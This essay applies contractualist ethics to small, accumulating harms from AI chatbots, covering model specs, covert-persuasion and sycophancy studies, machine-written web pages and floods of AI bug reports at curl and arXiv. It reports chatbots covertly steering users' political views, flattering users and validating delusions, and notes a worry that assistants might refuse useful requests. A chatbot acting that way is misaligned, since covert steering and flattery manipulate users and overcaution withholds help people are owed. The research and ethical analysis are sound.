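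The world has about eight billion people, so the company would run out of new people to delay in little more than a week. If it repeatedly started again, each person would lose about 46 seconds a year, or three-quarters of an hour in sixty years. These seconds accumulate within one life, but they still amount to much less than the engineer's forty hours. Running the assistant for decades therefore doesn't solve the problem for pairwise comparison.

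### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Some developers already think about replies in a similar way. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices" because many people with different intentions send it messages. The document suggests that Claude imagine a thousand users sending the same message and ask what response would be best for all of them.

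For example, a thousand people might ask which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Anthropic thinks Claude can probably answer. It wants Claude to be more hesitant if the message asks for step-by-step instructions for making such a gas. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others. Others are acceptable even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to other users is large. Anthropic adds that thinking in terms of policies can help when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

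A contractualist would often agree about such cases, since a person who might be poisoned has a stronger complaint than a curious user whom Claude refuses to help. But Anthropic weighs costs and benefits across everyone and treats harm as worse if it affects more people, which a contractualist who keeps the individualist restriction can't do.

The exercise is also designed for a different kind of harm, and it deals well with a rare user who might do something terrible. In the clips example, all the users are innocent, and each person on the network loses only a thousandth of a second to a thousand replies. Claude or Anthropic would see the harm only by imagining a number of replies closer to the real one.

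Elsewhere in the constitution, Anthropic does consider effects of scale. It notes that Claude talks with many people at once, so nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It therefore asks Claude to favour approaches that help people reason well, and to be wary of making people too dependent on AI or their views too uniform.

In October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The new version's values include minimising harm, which includes taking account of the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care, which includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI sets the boundaries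 and trains its models to respect them. Within those boundaries, businesses that build on a model direct how it is used in their products, and users direct its work.

This division of labour supports treating the model's general behaviour as the company's decision, at least where nobody else has chosen it. But a company can't prevent every harm by changing how its model behaves. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included this warning in a passage about the risks of any system that interacts with hundreds of millions of users. In the example of the clips, increasing the network's capacity might be easier than changing the assistant.

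A further question is whether the model itself should weigh the accumulated effects of its replies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against models that act on their own guesses about a user's deeper wishes or the right course for society. The company would rather the model raised overlooked consequences and helped people reflect on them. By that standard, an assistant that noticed the delays should point them out and leave the decision about clips to people. The company is also better placed to decide, because it can compare the network with and without the clips, whereas a model answering Pia has only her request.

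Mowshowitz also reports that users can now override OpenAI's principle about controlling and communicating side effects, which previously only OpenAI could change. He regrets this, although he mentions an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference. For a contractualist, it matters who suffers the side effect. Pia can agree to let the assistant clutter her own computer, but she can't consent to a slower network on behalf of a billion strangers. The Spec also contains limits that users can't remove, which *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) describes as firm limits that apply only where people need protection.

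### Users who ask for different things

So far, the company has sent clips to everyone, whether or not they wanted them. Suppose it makes text the default, and one in a hundred users asks for clips. Each person on the network then loses ten seconds a day instead of 17 minutes.

Responsibility for the remaining ten seconds is harder to assign. Anthropic generally holds what Claude does on its own judgement to a higher standard than what someone instructs it to do. It compares a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted with one who does so on the client's instructions. Both may act wrongly, but the first is more culpable. Similarly, the company bears more responsibility for clips it sends to people who never asked for them than for clips people request.

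But the company still decides for everyone whether users can ask for clips. Ten seconds a day come to about an hour a year. A user who can't read text would lose much more under a complete ban, so a contractualist should allow the option for her. A user who merely finds the clips amusing has a weaker case.

The users' requests also contribute to the delay, but that doesn't mean users should bear the burden of it. Jubb's *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility* gives a contractualist account of who should bear the burden of such harms. Jubb compares the objections that individuals could raise to different ways of distributing the burden, and chooses the distribution that faces the weakest objection. In his example, a new supermarket puts local shopkeepers out of business. On his view, the customers who switched contributed to the shopkeepers' loss but have no special obligation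 to them, and society as a whole should provide a safety net.

On Jubb's view, contributors should be liable only if they could have avoided contributing without much sacrifice, if paying wouldn't ruin them, and if the threat of having to pay wouldn't discourage valuable activities. Pia could easily have asked for text, but she had no practical way of finding out that it mattered. The company could measure the delays and change the default, so it meets the first condition much more clearly than she does.

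The condition about discouragement limits how much the company should pay. Jubb imagines that doctors who had to bear the full cost of every mistake would stop offering risky treatments, and patients who needed those treatments could complain. Similarly, a company liable for every harmful answer might make its assistant refuse useful requests. Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe, partly because such responses can leave people without information or support they need.

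### Rival companies with similar models

A company that would otherwise have to change its model may offer the excuse that its rivals' models do the same thing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a study of more than 350 models, provides some evidence for this. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they had different architectures and came from different companies. Someone who switches chatbots because of mistakes may therefore get many of the same ones from the new chatbot.

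But 60 per cent is far from complete agreement, and two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Agreement on test questions also doesn't show that rival companies would make the same decision about clips.

The harm isn't overdetermined just because several companies contribute to it. Suppose four companies each send a quarter of the billion daily clips. If one of them switches to text and its users stay, everyone gets back about four minutes a day, or 25 hours a year. That company makes a large difference on its own, and people can complain about it directly.

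The excuse works better if users want clips so much that they would immediately switch to a rival to get them, because each company can then claim that someone else will send them anyway. But a principle that lets a company send clips whenever its rivals would allows all four to send them, so anyone who loses 17 minutes a day has a strong complaint against it. As with the two killers, the excuse can't depend on all the companies accepting the same bad principle.

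It is harder to answer if one rival would send clips to all the users no matter what principles the others accepted. The second killer's victim could still object that he needed assurance about everyone else's conduct. People have much less reason to want such assurance about small delays, so a company that would go bankrupt if it switched alone is probably permitted to keep its clips for now.

Even then, the company has Scanlon's duty to help establish a norm, and it is more likely to succeed than one resident at a town meeting. With only four companies, one of them could publicly offer to switch if the others did, or ask a regulator to require text from all of them. A company that did neither couldn't excuse itself by saying it had too little influence to matter.

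Anthropic gives the excuse some weight but doesn't always accept it. When Claude assesses a possible harm, it should consider whether its answer would make a difference, which it may not if the information is freely available. But Anthropic doesn't want Claude to give out, without hesitation, detailed instructions for making dangerous gases, even if the user could find them elsewhere. Its reason is that this wouldn't fit Claude's character.

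### Who owes the justification

Treating the company as a single agent leaves out the people who work there. One engineer wrote the code for the clips, another tested it and a manager approved it, and each could say that a colleague would have done the job instead. Jubb doubts that liability should follow individual contributions when a group coordinates its actions, because the contributions of people who depend on one another are hard to measure. For example, there is no sensible way to divide the 17 minutes between the coder and the tester. His emphasis on control suggests looking instead for the people who could easily have changed the decision, such as the manager. But he leaves it to further work to explain how members of coordinated groups can be liable.

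The model may be unable to owe anyone a justification, because contractualism is about how agents should treat one another and assumes that they can understand reasons and act on them. Anthropic writes as if Claude can do this, hoping that it will be a "genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent". If it can, and if all its conversations belong to one agent, the model is like an old-style torturer who has turned the dial a billion times. If each conversation involves a separate agent, each has turned the dial only once. But each would still have good reason to ask Anthropic's question about policies, since the others are likely to answer the same message in much the same way.

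If the model isn't an agent of this kind, people can still take their complaints to the company. In one of Jubb's examples, a dog escapes from the garden while its owner is out for an hour and destroys the neighbour's washing. The owner did nothing wrong by leaving the dog there, but he must pay for the washing. A company could likewise owe compensation for something its model did, even if the model was not responsible and the company had taken reasonable care.

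This matters because developers don't choose everything their models do. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and as Constantin reports, the company admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Suppose nobody at the company had chosen clips, and the assistant had picked up the habit in training. At first, the company would be more like the dog's owner than a torturer. But companies can find out about such habits. Anthropic notes that it can see patterns across many interactions that individual conversations may not reveal. If the company knows about the clips and the delays, could switch to text in a week, and still leaves the assistant as it is, then it is choosing the clips.

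## Shared information: machine-written text and slight, repeated persuasion

The delays from the video clips are easy to add up because a second is the same length whoever loses it. The effects of chatbots on people's beliefs and reading are harder to add up. One reply might shift a user's opinion very slightly, and hundreds might shift it further. One machine-written page might make the web slightly less varied for everyone who reads it, and many careless pages might spoil a source of information that somebody later relies on for her health. One output does almost nothing in any of these cases, but different people can complain in each, and some have much stronger complaints than others.

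### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Many people worry that a company could quietly use its chatbot to change voters' minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 registered voters in three American states. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the researchers had built. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

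The table shows how far people moved towards the side the chatbot argued for.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The one-point estimate is compatible with no effect. The change on the five-point scale is better evidence that covert persuasion had an effect. That scale combines three questions, and the change narrowly passed the researchers' one-sided test for statistical significance.

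The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to persuade anybody. It raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The effect also didn't clearly grow from week to week. A second mention of basic income may therefore add nothing to the effect of the first, whereas the harm from paint may grow in proportion to the number of cans.

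A determined company might have a larger effect, since the researchers told their chatbot to be restrained and changed only its instructions, not its training. But they chose basic income because few Americans have firm views about it, and they expect an even smaller effect on a more divisive issue.

### One percentage point in a close vote

Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size "could matter in a close election". Their chatbot argued against both supporters and opponents, so its effects would have partly cancelled out in a real vote. A company that wanted a particular result would argue for one side.

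Suppose that ten million people vote on a basic income. Five million of them use the company's chatbot, and covert persuasion switches one in a hundred of those users from No to Yes. A proposal that would have lost by 49.6 per cent to 50.4 now wins by 50.1 to 49.9. If the result without persuasion would have been 48 to 52, the proposal would still have lost.

Each user has about a one-in-a-hundred chance of voting differently, and she may not regret it if she does. If that were her only complaint, it would be about as weak as that of a passenger whose train Nora delays by a minute.

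Someone can lose much more from the result of the vote. Suppose the government pays for the basic income by abolishing a disability benefit, and Marta, who may never have used the chatbot, loses $8,000 a year. She doesn't have to combine her complaint with anyone else's, because one company chose to persuade all five million users. But she can't simply complain about the money. Leo, who is out of work, would have gone without a similar sum if the proposal had failed, and Marta would have had to accept her loss if it had passed in a fair vote.

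Marta can still object to how the company influenced the decision, since Scanlon lets people object to the way a principle assigns a burden. Suppose a principle permits a company to steer its users covertly as long as it barely affects any one of them. In a close vote, the company can then choose who bears the burden while everyone believes the voters are choosing. Leo has the same reason to object, because next time the company may steer people against him. The users can object too, because they can't allow for the bias of an interested party if they don't know that one is speaking to them.

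The company's only objection to a ban is that it would have to argue openly, which is a small burden. Marta, Leo and the users can therefore reasonably reject the permission. Their complaint doesn't depend on any particular vote being close, because they have to live under the principle without knowing which votes will be close.

On this explanation, the wrong depends more on concealment than on the size of the effect. The open conversation moved people about ten times as far as the covert one, but they could see what the chatbot was doing and could argue back. The concealment was imperfect, since users of the covert version rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than other participants did and were less willing to recommend it.

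A model might also lean to one side because of its training, without anyone at the company knowing. Nobody would then be hiding anything, but voters would still have reason to want the company to check for such a lean. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to show up in a chatbot's replies, so outsiders can audit those replies for it. Regular tests would be a small burden on the company, and people could reject a principle that excused it from running them.

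### Small pushes on one user

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that effects that build up through ordinary use get too little attention in discussions of AI safety. They imagine someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and plausible, but over many conversations the assistant keeps confirming the same story in terms she has already accepted. A reviewer who read only one answer would find nothing wrong with it.

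Their Trajectory Neglect Thesis holds that people underestimate harms that depend on a history of use when they concentrate on vivid catastrophes, identifiable incidents or single outputs. This is close to Scanlon's reason for judging the principle instead of the single act. A company that approves a chatbot because each reply is acceptable can overlook the harm the replies do together, as can a town that approves each can of paint separately.

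But Li and colleagues warn against assuming that repeated use is harmful. Repetition also helps people learn, and a later reply can correct an earlier one. They cite a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues that compared different kinds of chatbot and conversation and found no significant effects on the outcomes it measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers hadn't assigned the amount of use at random, so something else may explain the difference. Li and colleagues think anyone who claims an accumulated harm has to say what the harm is and show that AI use contributes to it.

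Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024) suggest in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* that someone may not mind a single dismissive or tactless reply, but that many of them could damage her well-being or her view of herself.

The evidence about flattery is better. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that agreed with them, while others had a neutral chatbot, a challenging one or none. At the end, the flattered users rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral chatbot. They had also become nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. But they spent no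 less time with other people, and the difference in satisfaction was small and came from a measure the researchers had classed as exploratory.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) gave 992 people relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot came mainly from repeated exposure, not from personalisation. Feeling closer to a chatbot could make later flattery more effective, though it isn't a harm in itself.

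A few users may suffer much more than the average user. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports, about half of them first-hand. The chatbot validated the person's beliefs in 59 of the reports and challenged them in only three. Reports like these can't establish how common the problem is or how often the chatbot caused it.

All the pushes in these cases affect the same person, so a contractualist can add them up. The principle to test is that a developer may make its chatbot as agreeable as users like, provided that no single reply harms them. An ordinary user can complain of losing about a fifth of a point of satisfaction. This has to be weighed against the complaints of people who would miss the flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 54.6 per cent chose the flattering chatbot and tended to say it understood them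 best.

The same user often has both complaints, since she enjoys the replies now but is less happy with her friends later. A contractualist might let her decide for herself if knowing about the risk enables her to protect herself. But *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed what people thought of the flattering AI without reducing its effect on them. If that is right, the developer can't answer her complaint just by adding a label.

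Someone who loses touch with reality has a far stronger complaint than anyone who would miss a chatbot's agreement. The developer could train the chatbot to stop confirming a user's beliefs when she shows signs of delusion, which would place almost no burden on other users. People can reject a principle that doesn't require this, even if such cases are very rare, because even a small risk of delusion is worse than any burden the safeguard would place on anyone.

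### When everyone's writing becomes more alike

A writer who takes an idea from a chatbot may improve her own text. But if many writers do the same, their texts may become more alike.

Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, found both effects in an experiment with 644 writers. Participants wrote metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. Some worked alone, some received five AI-generated metaphors to use or adapt, and others thought of their own metaphor and used AI only to explain it. Raters who didn't know which method a writer had used scored the metaphors from the group given AI ideas three to four points higher out of 100 for aptness and explanation. But these metaphors were more alike than the ones people wrote alone. When AI helped only with the explanation, the metaphors were about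 as varied as those written alone.

In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) studied Change.org, a petition website that introduced an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. By comparing the countries, they estimated that access to the tool made petitions 23 per cent more similar and about 54 words longer. Raters thought petitions by people with access to the tool were better written and more persuasive, but these petitions attracted no more signatures or comments.

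The 23 per cent figure may be too high. Studies of this kind use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers and measure how closely the lists match. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, show that the match can depend on text length. Liu had earlier reported that conservatives' comments on Reddit, but not liberals', became more alike after 2022. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, 81 per cent of this difference remained. They list the petition study among those that could have the same problem. They see less risk in experiments that use a suitable language model to compare groups at a single time, as Dong and Yakura's does. An earlier experiment found that writers who received an AI idea produced more similar short stories, and this result held when Liu and Shu retested it.

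If writing does become more alike, its readers can complain. Each of Nora's passengers loses a minute once, but a regular reader would lose a little variety every day, so her losses would add up within one life. Still, her objection to a principle that lets everyone take ideas from AI whenever this improves their text would be weak, because duller reading is not a serious burden and she also benefits if the writing is more apt. She can't add that the culture as a whole is poorer, because the impersonalist restriction excludes that reason.

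Most writers wouldn't have a strong complaint against a ban either. They would lose a few rating points, and part of that advantage may disappear once everyone has it. Petitions compete for attention, which could be one reason better-written ones didn't gain more support.

A more modest principle would ask writers to start with their own ideas but let them use AI for the wording. Native English speakers in Dong and Yakura's experiment kept most of their gain in aptness and explanation when they worked this way. Those writing in a second language lost more than half of theirs, so they could object that the principle burdens them more. The complaints on both sides are so slight that it is hard to conclude that someone who takes an idea for a petition from a chatbot does anything wrong.

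The developer is in a better position to help because it chooses how the tool works for everyone. It could ask users for an idea of their own before offering any, which would take each user a few moments. Making the model's output more random is less promising. When Dong and Yakura set one model to the highest level of randomness to make its metaphors more varied, about one word in seven was gibberish.

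### Machine-written pages and the people who rely on them

Estimates of how much of the web is machine-written depend on which pages researchers count. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published English-language websites. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined English-language pages of any age. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages in many languages and corrected for errors in the AI-detection software.

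| Study | Pages | Share with signs of AI writing or editing |
|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Old and new pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated pages published since ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | Over a third |
| Visokay and colleagues | Old and new pages, August 2026 | About 24% |

The Pew Research Center, which ran the study by Bestvater and colleagues, notes that only 10 to 15 per cent of pages give a publication date, so the figure of over a third may not hold for undated pages. Visokay and colleagues found that growth had sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023 and 2024 to 8.1 since then.

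Machine-written text isn't necessarily unreliable. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written sites resembled one another more in meaning and were more cheerful, but they found no significant evidence that the spread of AI text had made the web less accurate. Three-quarters of the Americans they surveyed believed it had. Some pages can still be very bad even if average accuracy hasn't fallen. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) gives early examples, including fake travel guides on Amazon and news sites written almost entirely by machine that appeared in search results.

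Suppose Lena finds a wild plant and checks five websites to see whether she can eat it. All five list it as safe. A machine wrote all five pages, nobody checked them, and they all contain the same mistake. Lena eats the plant and her liver fails. If any one of the pages had not existed, she would have trusted the other four, so each publisher can say that his page made no difference.

This excuse fails for the same reason as it did for the two killers. If everyone accepted the principle that publishers needn't check a page when other sites already agree with it, all five could publish the mistake without breaking that principle. Lena would lose her health, while checking would take each publisher perhaps an hour. She can object to the principle on her own behalf, without adding her loss to anyone else's.

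The comparison is less clear if we consider people's prospects before anyone eats the plant. If a reader's risk of death is one in a million, like that of each train passenger, her expected loss is 26 minutes, less than the hour a publisher would spend checking. But she also faces risks from unchecked pages about medicines, electrical wiring and car repairs. If we add these risks together, as Fried's approach would allow, her complaint may be stronger than the publisher's. A narrower principle that required checks only where a mistake could injure someone would also take publishers much less time.

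A publisher who uses AI to produce ten thousand such pages might object that checking them would take ten thousand hours. His complaint grows with the number of pages he wants to publish, just as the complaint against a ban from the man with a thousand cans of paint grew with the amount he wanted to pour. But the publisher can avoid most of this burden by publishing only as many pages as he can check. He would then lose the income from the other pages, but he has much less reason to insist on that income than Lena has to want reliable information about poison.

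Pages can affect people who never read them, because developers use text from the web to train new models. Dolezal and colleagues discuss the danger of model collapse, in which models get worse after training on the output of earlier models. Any one page would contribute almost nothing to this. If collapse happened, someone who relied on the resulting models for medical information could have a serious complaint about a principle that let everyone publish machine-written text without labelling it. It isn't yet known whether collapse would occur when the text comes from many different models, so her complaint is about a risk of uncertain size. Even so, adding a label that training software could read would be a very small burden on a publisher.

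Readers can still partly protect themselves by choosing their sources. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on 27.5 per cent of pages on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, but only 11.6 per cent of pages on the most connected. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of it on about 1 per cent of American government and university pages. If Lena could easily have consulted a university's botany department, her complaint against the five publishers is somewhat weaker.

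That makes it more important for such institutions to keep checking what they publish. If they generally check, and people need them to, Scanlon's Principle of Established Practices applies. A botanist who posts an unchecked machine-written page on the department's website violates that practice, even if the page turns out to be accurate. A gardening blogger may have no such practice to follow. On Scanlon's account, he should then help establish one, for example by labelling his machine-written pages and asking other bloggers to do the same. Until they do, he still has Lena's reason to check anything he says about which plants are safe to eat.

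## Institutions flooded with machine-written submissions

When someone sends a bug report to a software project or a paper to a journal, a person there has to read it or decide not to, whereas nobody has to read a careless web page about wild plants. Language models have made such submissions very easy to write, but assessing them still takes human time. One more submission makes hardly any difference, but enough of them can lead an institution to stop accepting any.

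### The curl project closes for July

Curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. He and a small team maintain it, and they used to pay people who reported vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could exploit.

During 2025 the team received more and more worthless reports written with AI. The share of all reports that described a real vulnerability fell below 5 per cent, according to another developer, Jannis Leidel, whom Willison (2026) quotes. At that rate the maintainers had to read, on average, more than twenty reports to find one vulnerability. They stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026.

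The junk reports soon stopped, but good ones took their place. Nearly all of them involved AI, Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos*, and 15 to 16 per cent described a real vulnerability, a slightly higher share than before the flood of AI reports. By late May the team was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. On one public holiday that month, 18 arrived within 24 hours, which Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, compares to two months' worth two years earlier. Someone has to verify each report and, if the vulnerability is real, write a patch and a public warning. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) says that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time.

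The team then refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, except those from customers with paid support contracts, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. Stenberg (2026) writes in *What the bliss taught us* that the maintainers felt relieved within days and no emergency arose, though he could not yet rule out that attackers had gained from the pause. The team feared a surge of reports when it reopened, but received only seven in the first week, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*.

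By early September the team had an extensive queue again. In October it brought a release forward by a few weeks because of one serious flaw, and fixed 21 lesser ones at the same time, as Stenberg (2026) records in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. If the channel had stayed shut, the maintainers might not have heard about the serious flaw until someone had exploited it.

### What one more report does to a queue

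In a simple model, the delay caused by one extra report depends on how busy the team already is. Suppose the team can assess *c* reports a day and *r* arrive, with arrivals and assessment times both varying at random. If *r* is less than *c*, a report waits on average 1/(*c* − *r*) days for a decision, including the time someone spends assessing it. One extra report delays all the others by a total of *r*/(*c* − *r*)² days. The table assumes that the team can assess ten reports a day.

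| Reports arriving each day | Average wait for a decision | Total delay that one more report causes others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 0.2 days |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 days |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 990 days |
| More than 10 | Grows without limit | Every later report waits longer |
| Any number, once the channel has closed | No decision | None |

The 990 days of delay are spread across many people. Assessing the extra report takes about a tenth of a day, so each of the thousands of reports behind it before the team next clears its queue waits roughly that much longer. The other reporters are therefore in the position of Nora's passengers.

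Someone who sends a report usually can't see the queue. If she thinks that 5, 9 and 9.9 reports a day are equally likely, she should expect to delay other people by about 333 days in total, and almost all of that delay comes from the chance that the team is close to its limit. Anyone who had read Stenberg's account in May could no longer assume that the team had time to spare.

If more than ten reports keep arriving every day, the team has to work longer, read less carefully or close the channel. Once the channel is closed, another report makes no difference. In July someone emailed a report to Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it.

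A closed channel differs from Parfit's dead lake because the people who closed it can reopen it. Whether they are willing to depends on how many reports they expect. Someone who spends July preparing fifty unchecked reports for August isn't adding to anyone's work yet, but if maintainers know that many people are doing this, they have a reason to keep the channel closed.

AI tools also lead different people to the same flaws. In November 2026 a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl's maintainers 45 reports at once, which they had asked for. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg writes that other people would probably have found the same problems and reported them separately. When five people report the same flaw, the benefit is overdetermined, because curl's users would have been just as safe if any one of the five had not reported it. But each report still adds work, because somebody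 has to read it.

### Papers, code changes and old games

ArXiv is a website where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and some other fields post papers before peer review. Its moderators are volunteers. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. On 1 October arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, with no more than three active at a time. It calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

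Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,000 submissions in October. The daily average was about 1,350 in both September and October, but October is a day longer. Submissions had grown by nearly 3 per cent a month over the previous two years, so the cap may have slowed that growth a little, though one month is too short to tell.

More machine-written work doesn't always overwhelm the people who check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average developer went from 21 proposed code changes a month to 44. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written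 change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

The reviewers' work changed a great deal, however.

| | Before or early in the study | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The total number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. The company coped mainly by having software do more of the checking. He and colleagues warn that their measures could miss security incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and that this company, with its unlimited budget for AI tools, was an unusually favourable case. The company also employs both the developers and the reviewers, so a manager can stop a developer who wastes reviewers' time, whereas curl's maintainers have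 no such power over strangers.

The hobbyist site decomp.dev had a different problem. It tracked volunteers' progress in reconstructing the source code of video games, work that could take a team years. On 15 October 2026 its administrator, known as Encounter, announced that the site was shutting down because AI had broken the community. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Encounter could no longer keep track of which projects people were leading. Opportunists were also taking volunteers' unfinished code, having AI complete it and racing to release a barely working game. *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that the site only partly closed, hiding its public index and refusing new projects but still tracking existing ones.

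More moderators might have helped Encounter sort the projects, but they couldn't have given the volunteers back the fun of watching a game's progress bar rise when, in Encounter's words, "every fraction of a percent took real human effort". Someone who uses AI to reconstruct a game on his own takes nobody's time and may please people who want to play it on a new machine. The volunteers have a better complaint against people who take their half-finished work, because those people benefit from the volunteers' effort while making it less worthwhile.

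### What maintainers and honest submitters can object to

Suppose curl gets 400 reports a year and each takes a maintainer two hours. One report is a small nuisance, but together they take 800 hours, or twenty working weeks, from the same few people. If a reporter would need an hour to check a report before sending it, a maintainer can easily reject a principle that lets everyone skip the check.

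Stenberg admits that the maintainers could escape the burden by ignoring the reports, but says that they feel responsible for software they have helped put on so many devices. Still, like Scanlon's walker by the pond, they can object if everyone else does nothing. They can therefore reject a principle under which companies build products on curl and leave a few people to deal with all the reports.

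Stenberg had hoped that some of these companies would pay for more developers. When the channel closed in July, a support contract became the only way to get a report read, yet no new customers signed up. He concluded that the companies weren't worried. Each company may instead have expected the maintainers to cope or another company to pay.

Honest submitters can complain that they wait longer, though any one person's junk usually adds little to the wait. A researcher who submits often can add up her own delays, as a maintainer can add up the hours. She may also find it harder to show that her work is good. Reviewers used to take clear, thorough writing as a sign of months of effort, but Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that it no longer separates good papers from bad, because anyone can now produce it on demand. He wants reviewers to mostly disregard the prose. That might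 help a careful researcher who writes poorly, but one who has spent years learning to write well would lose an advantage.

People who never submit anything can have the strongest complaint. Suppose a report in curl's queue describes a flaw in a hospital's equipment, and an attacker exploits the flaw before a maintainer reads the report. A patient harmed as a result can object to a principle that lets people fill the queue with unchecked reports. She could also object to one that lets the maintainers close the channel permanently without warning. She would find it harder to object to one that lets them rest for a month, since that adds little to anyone's risk and may keep them from giving up.

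### Disclosure, fees, quotas and bans

A rule requiring people to say whether they used AI places almost no burden on them. Curl added this question to its form, but people stopped admitting AI use after three or four reports. If everyone accepted the rule, it might help maintainers decide what to read first. In practice it gave liars an advantage, and an honest reporter can object that her answer invites suspicion while a dishonest reporter gets a normal reading. Now that nearly every report involves AI, maintainers would learn very little from the answer.

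Fees don't rely on submitters' honesty. Curl could take a $50 deposit with each report and return it if the report described any real problem. Earlier in 2026, about 15 per cent of reports described a vulnerability and another 43 per cent an ordinary bug, so at those rates reporters would lose about four in ten deposits. A student who had found a serious flaw might decide not to risk $50, and both she and curl's users could object to the deposit for that reason. The project could answer her objection by waiving the deposit for anyone who asked, but people with junk to send would ask too.

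A deposit would also do little about a flood of good reports. Of the 45 that Anthropic's scanner produced, the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three described no bug, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Anthropic would have forfeited $200 in deposits, but the team spent days assessing the reports, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them.

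A company that searches for flaws on this scale is in a better position to help than the student. The maintainers could reasonably ask it to spread out its reports, supply working patches or pay someone to deal with the reports. Stenberg had to spread out Anthropic's reports himself, filing them over several days to spare his colleagues.

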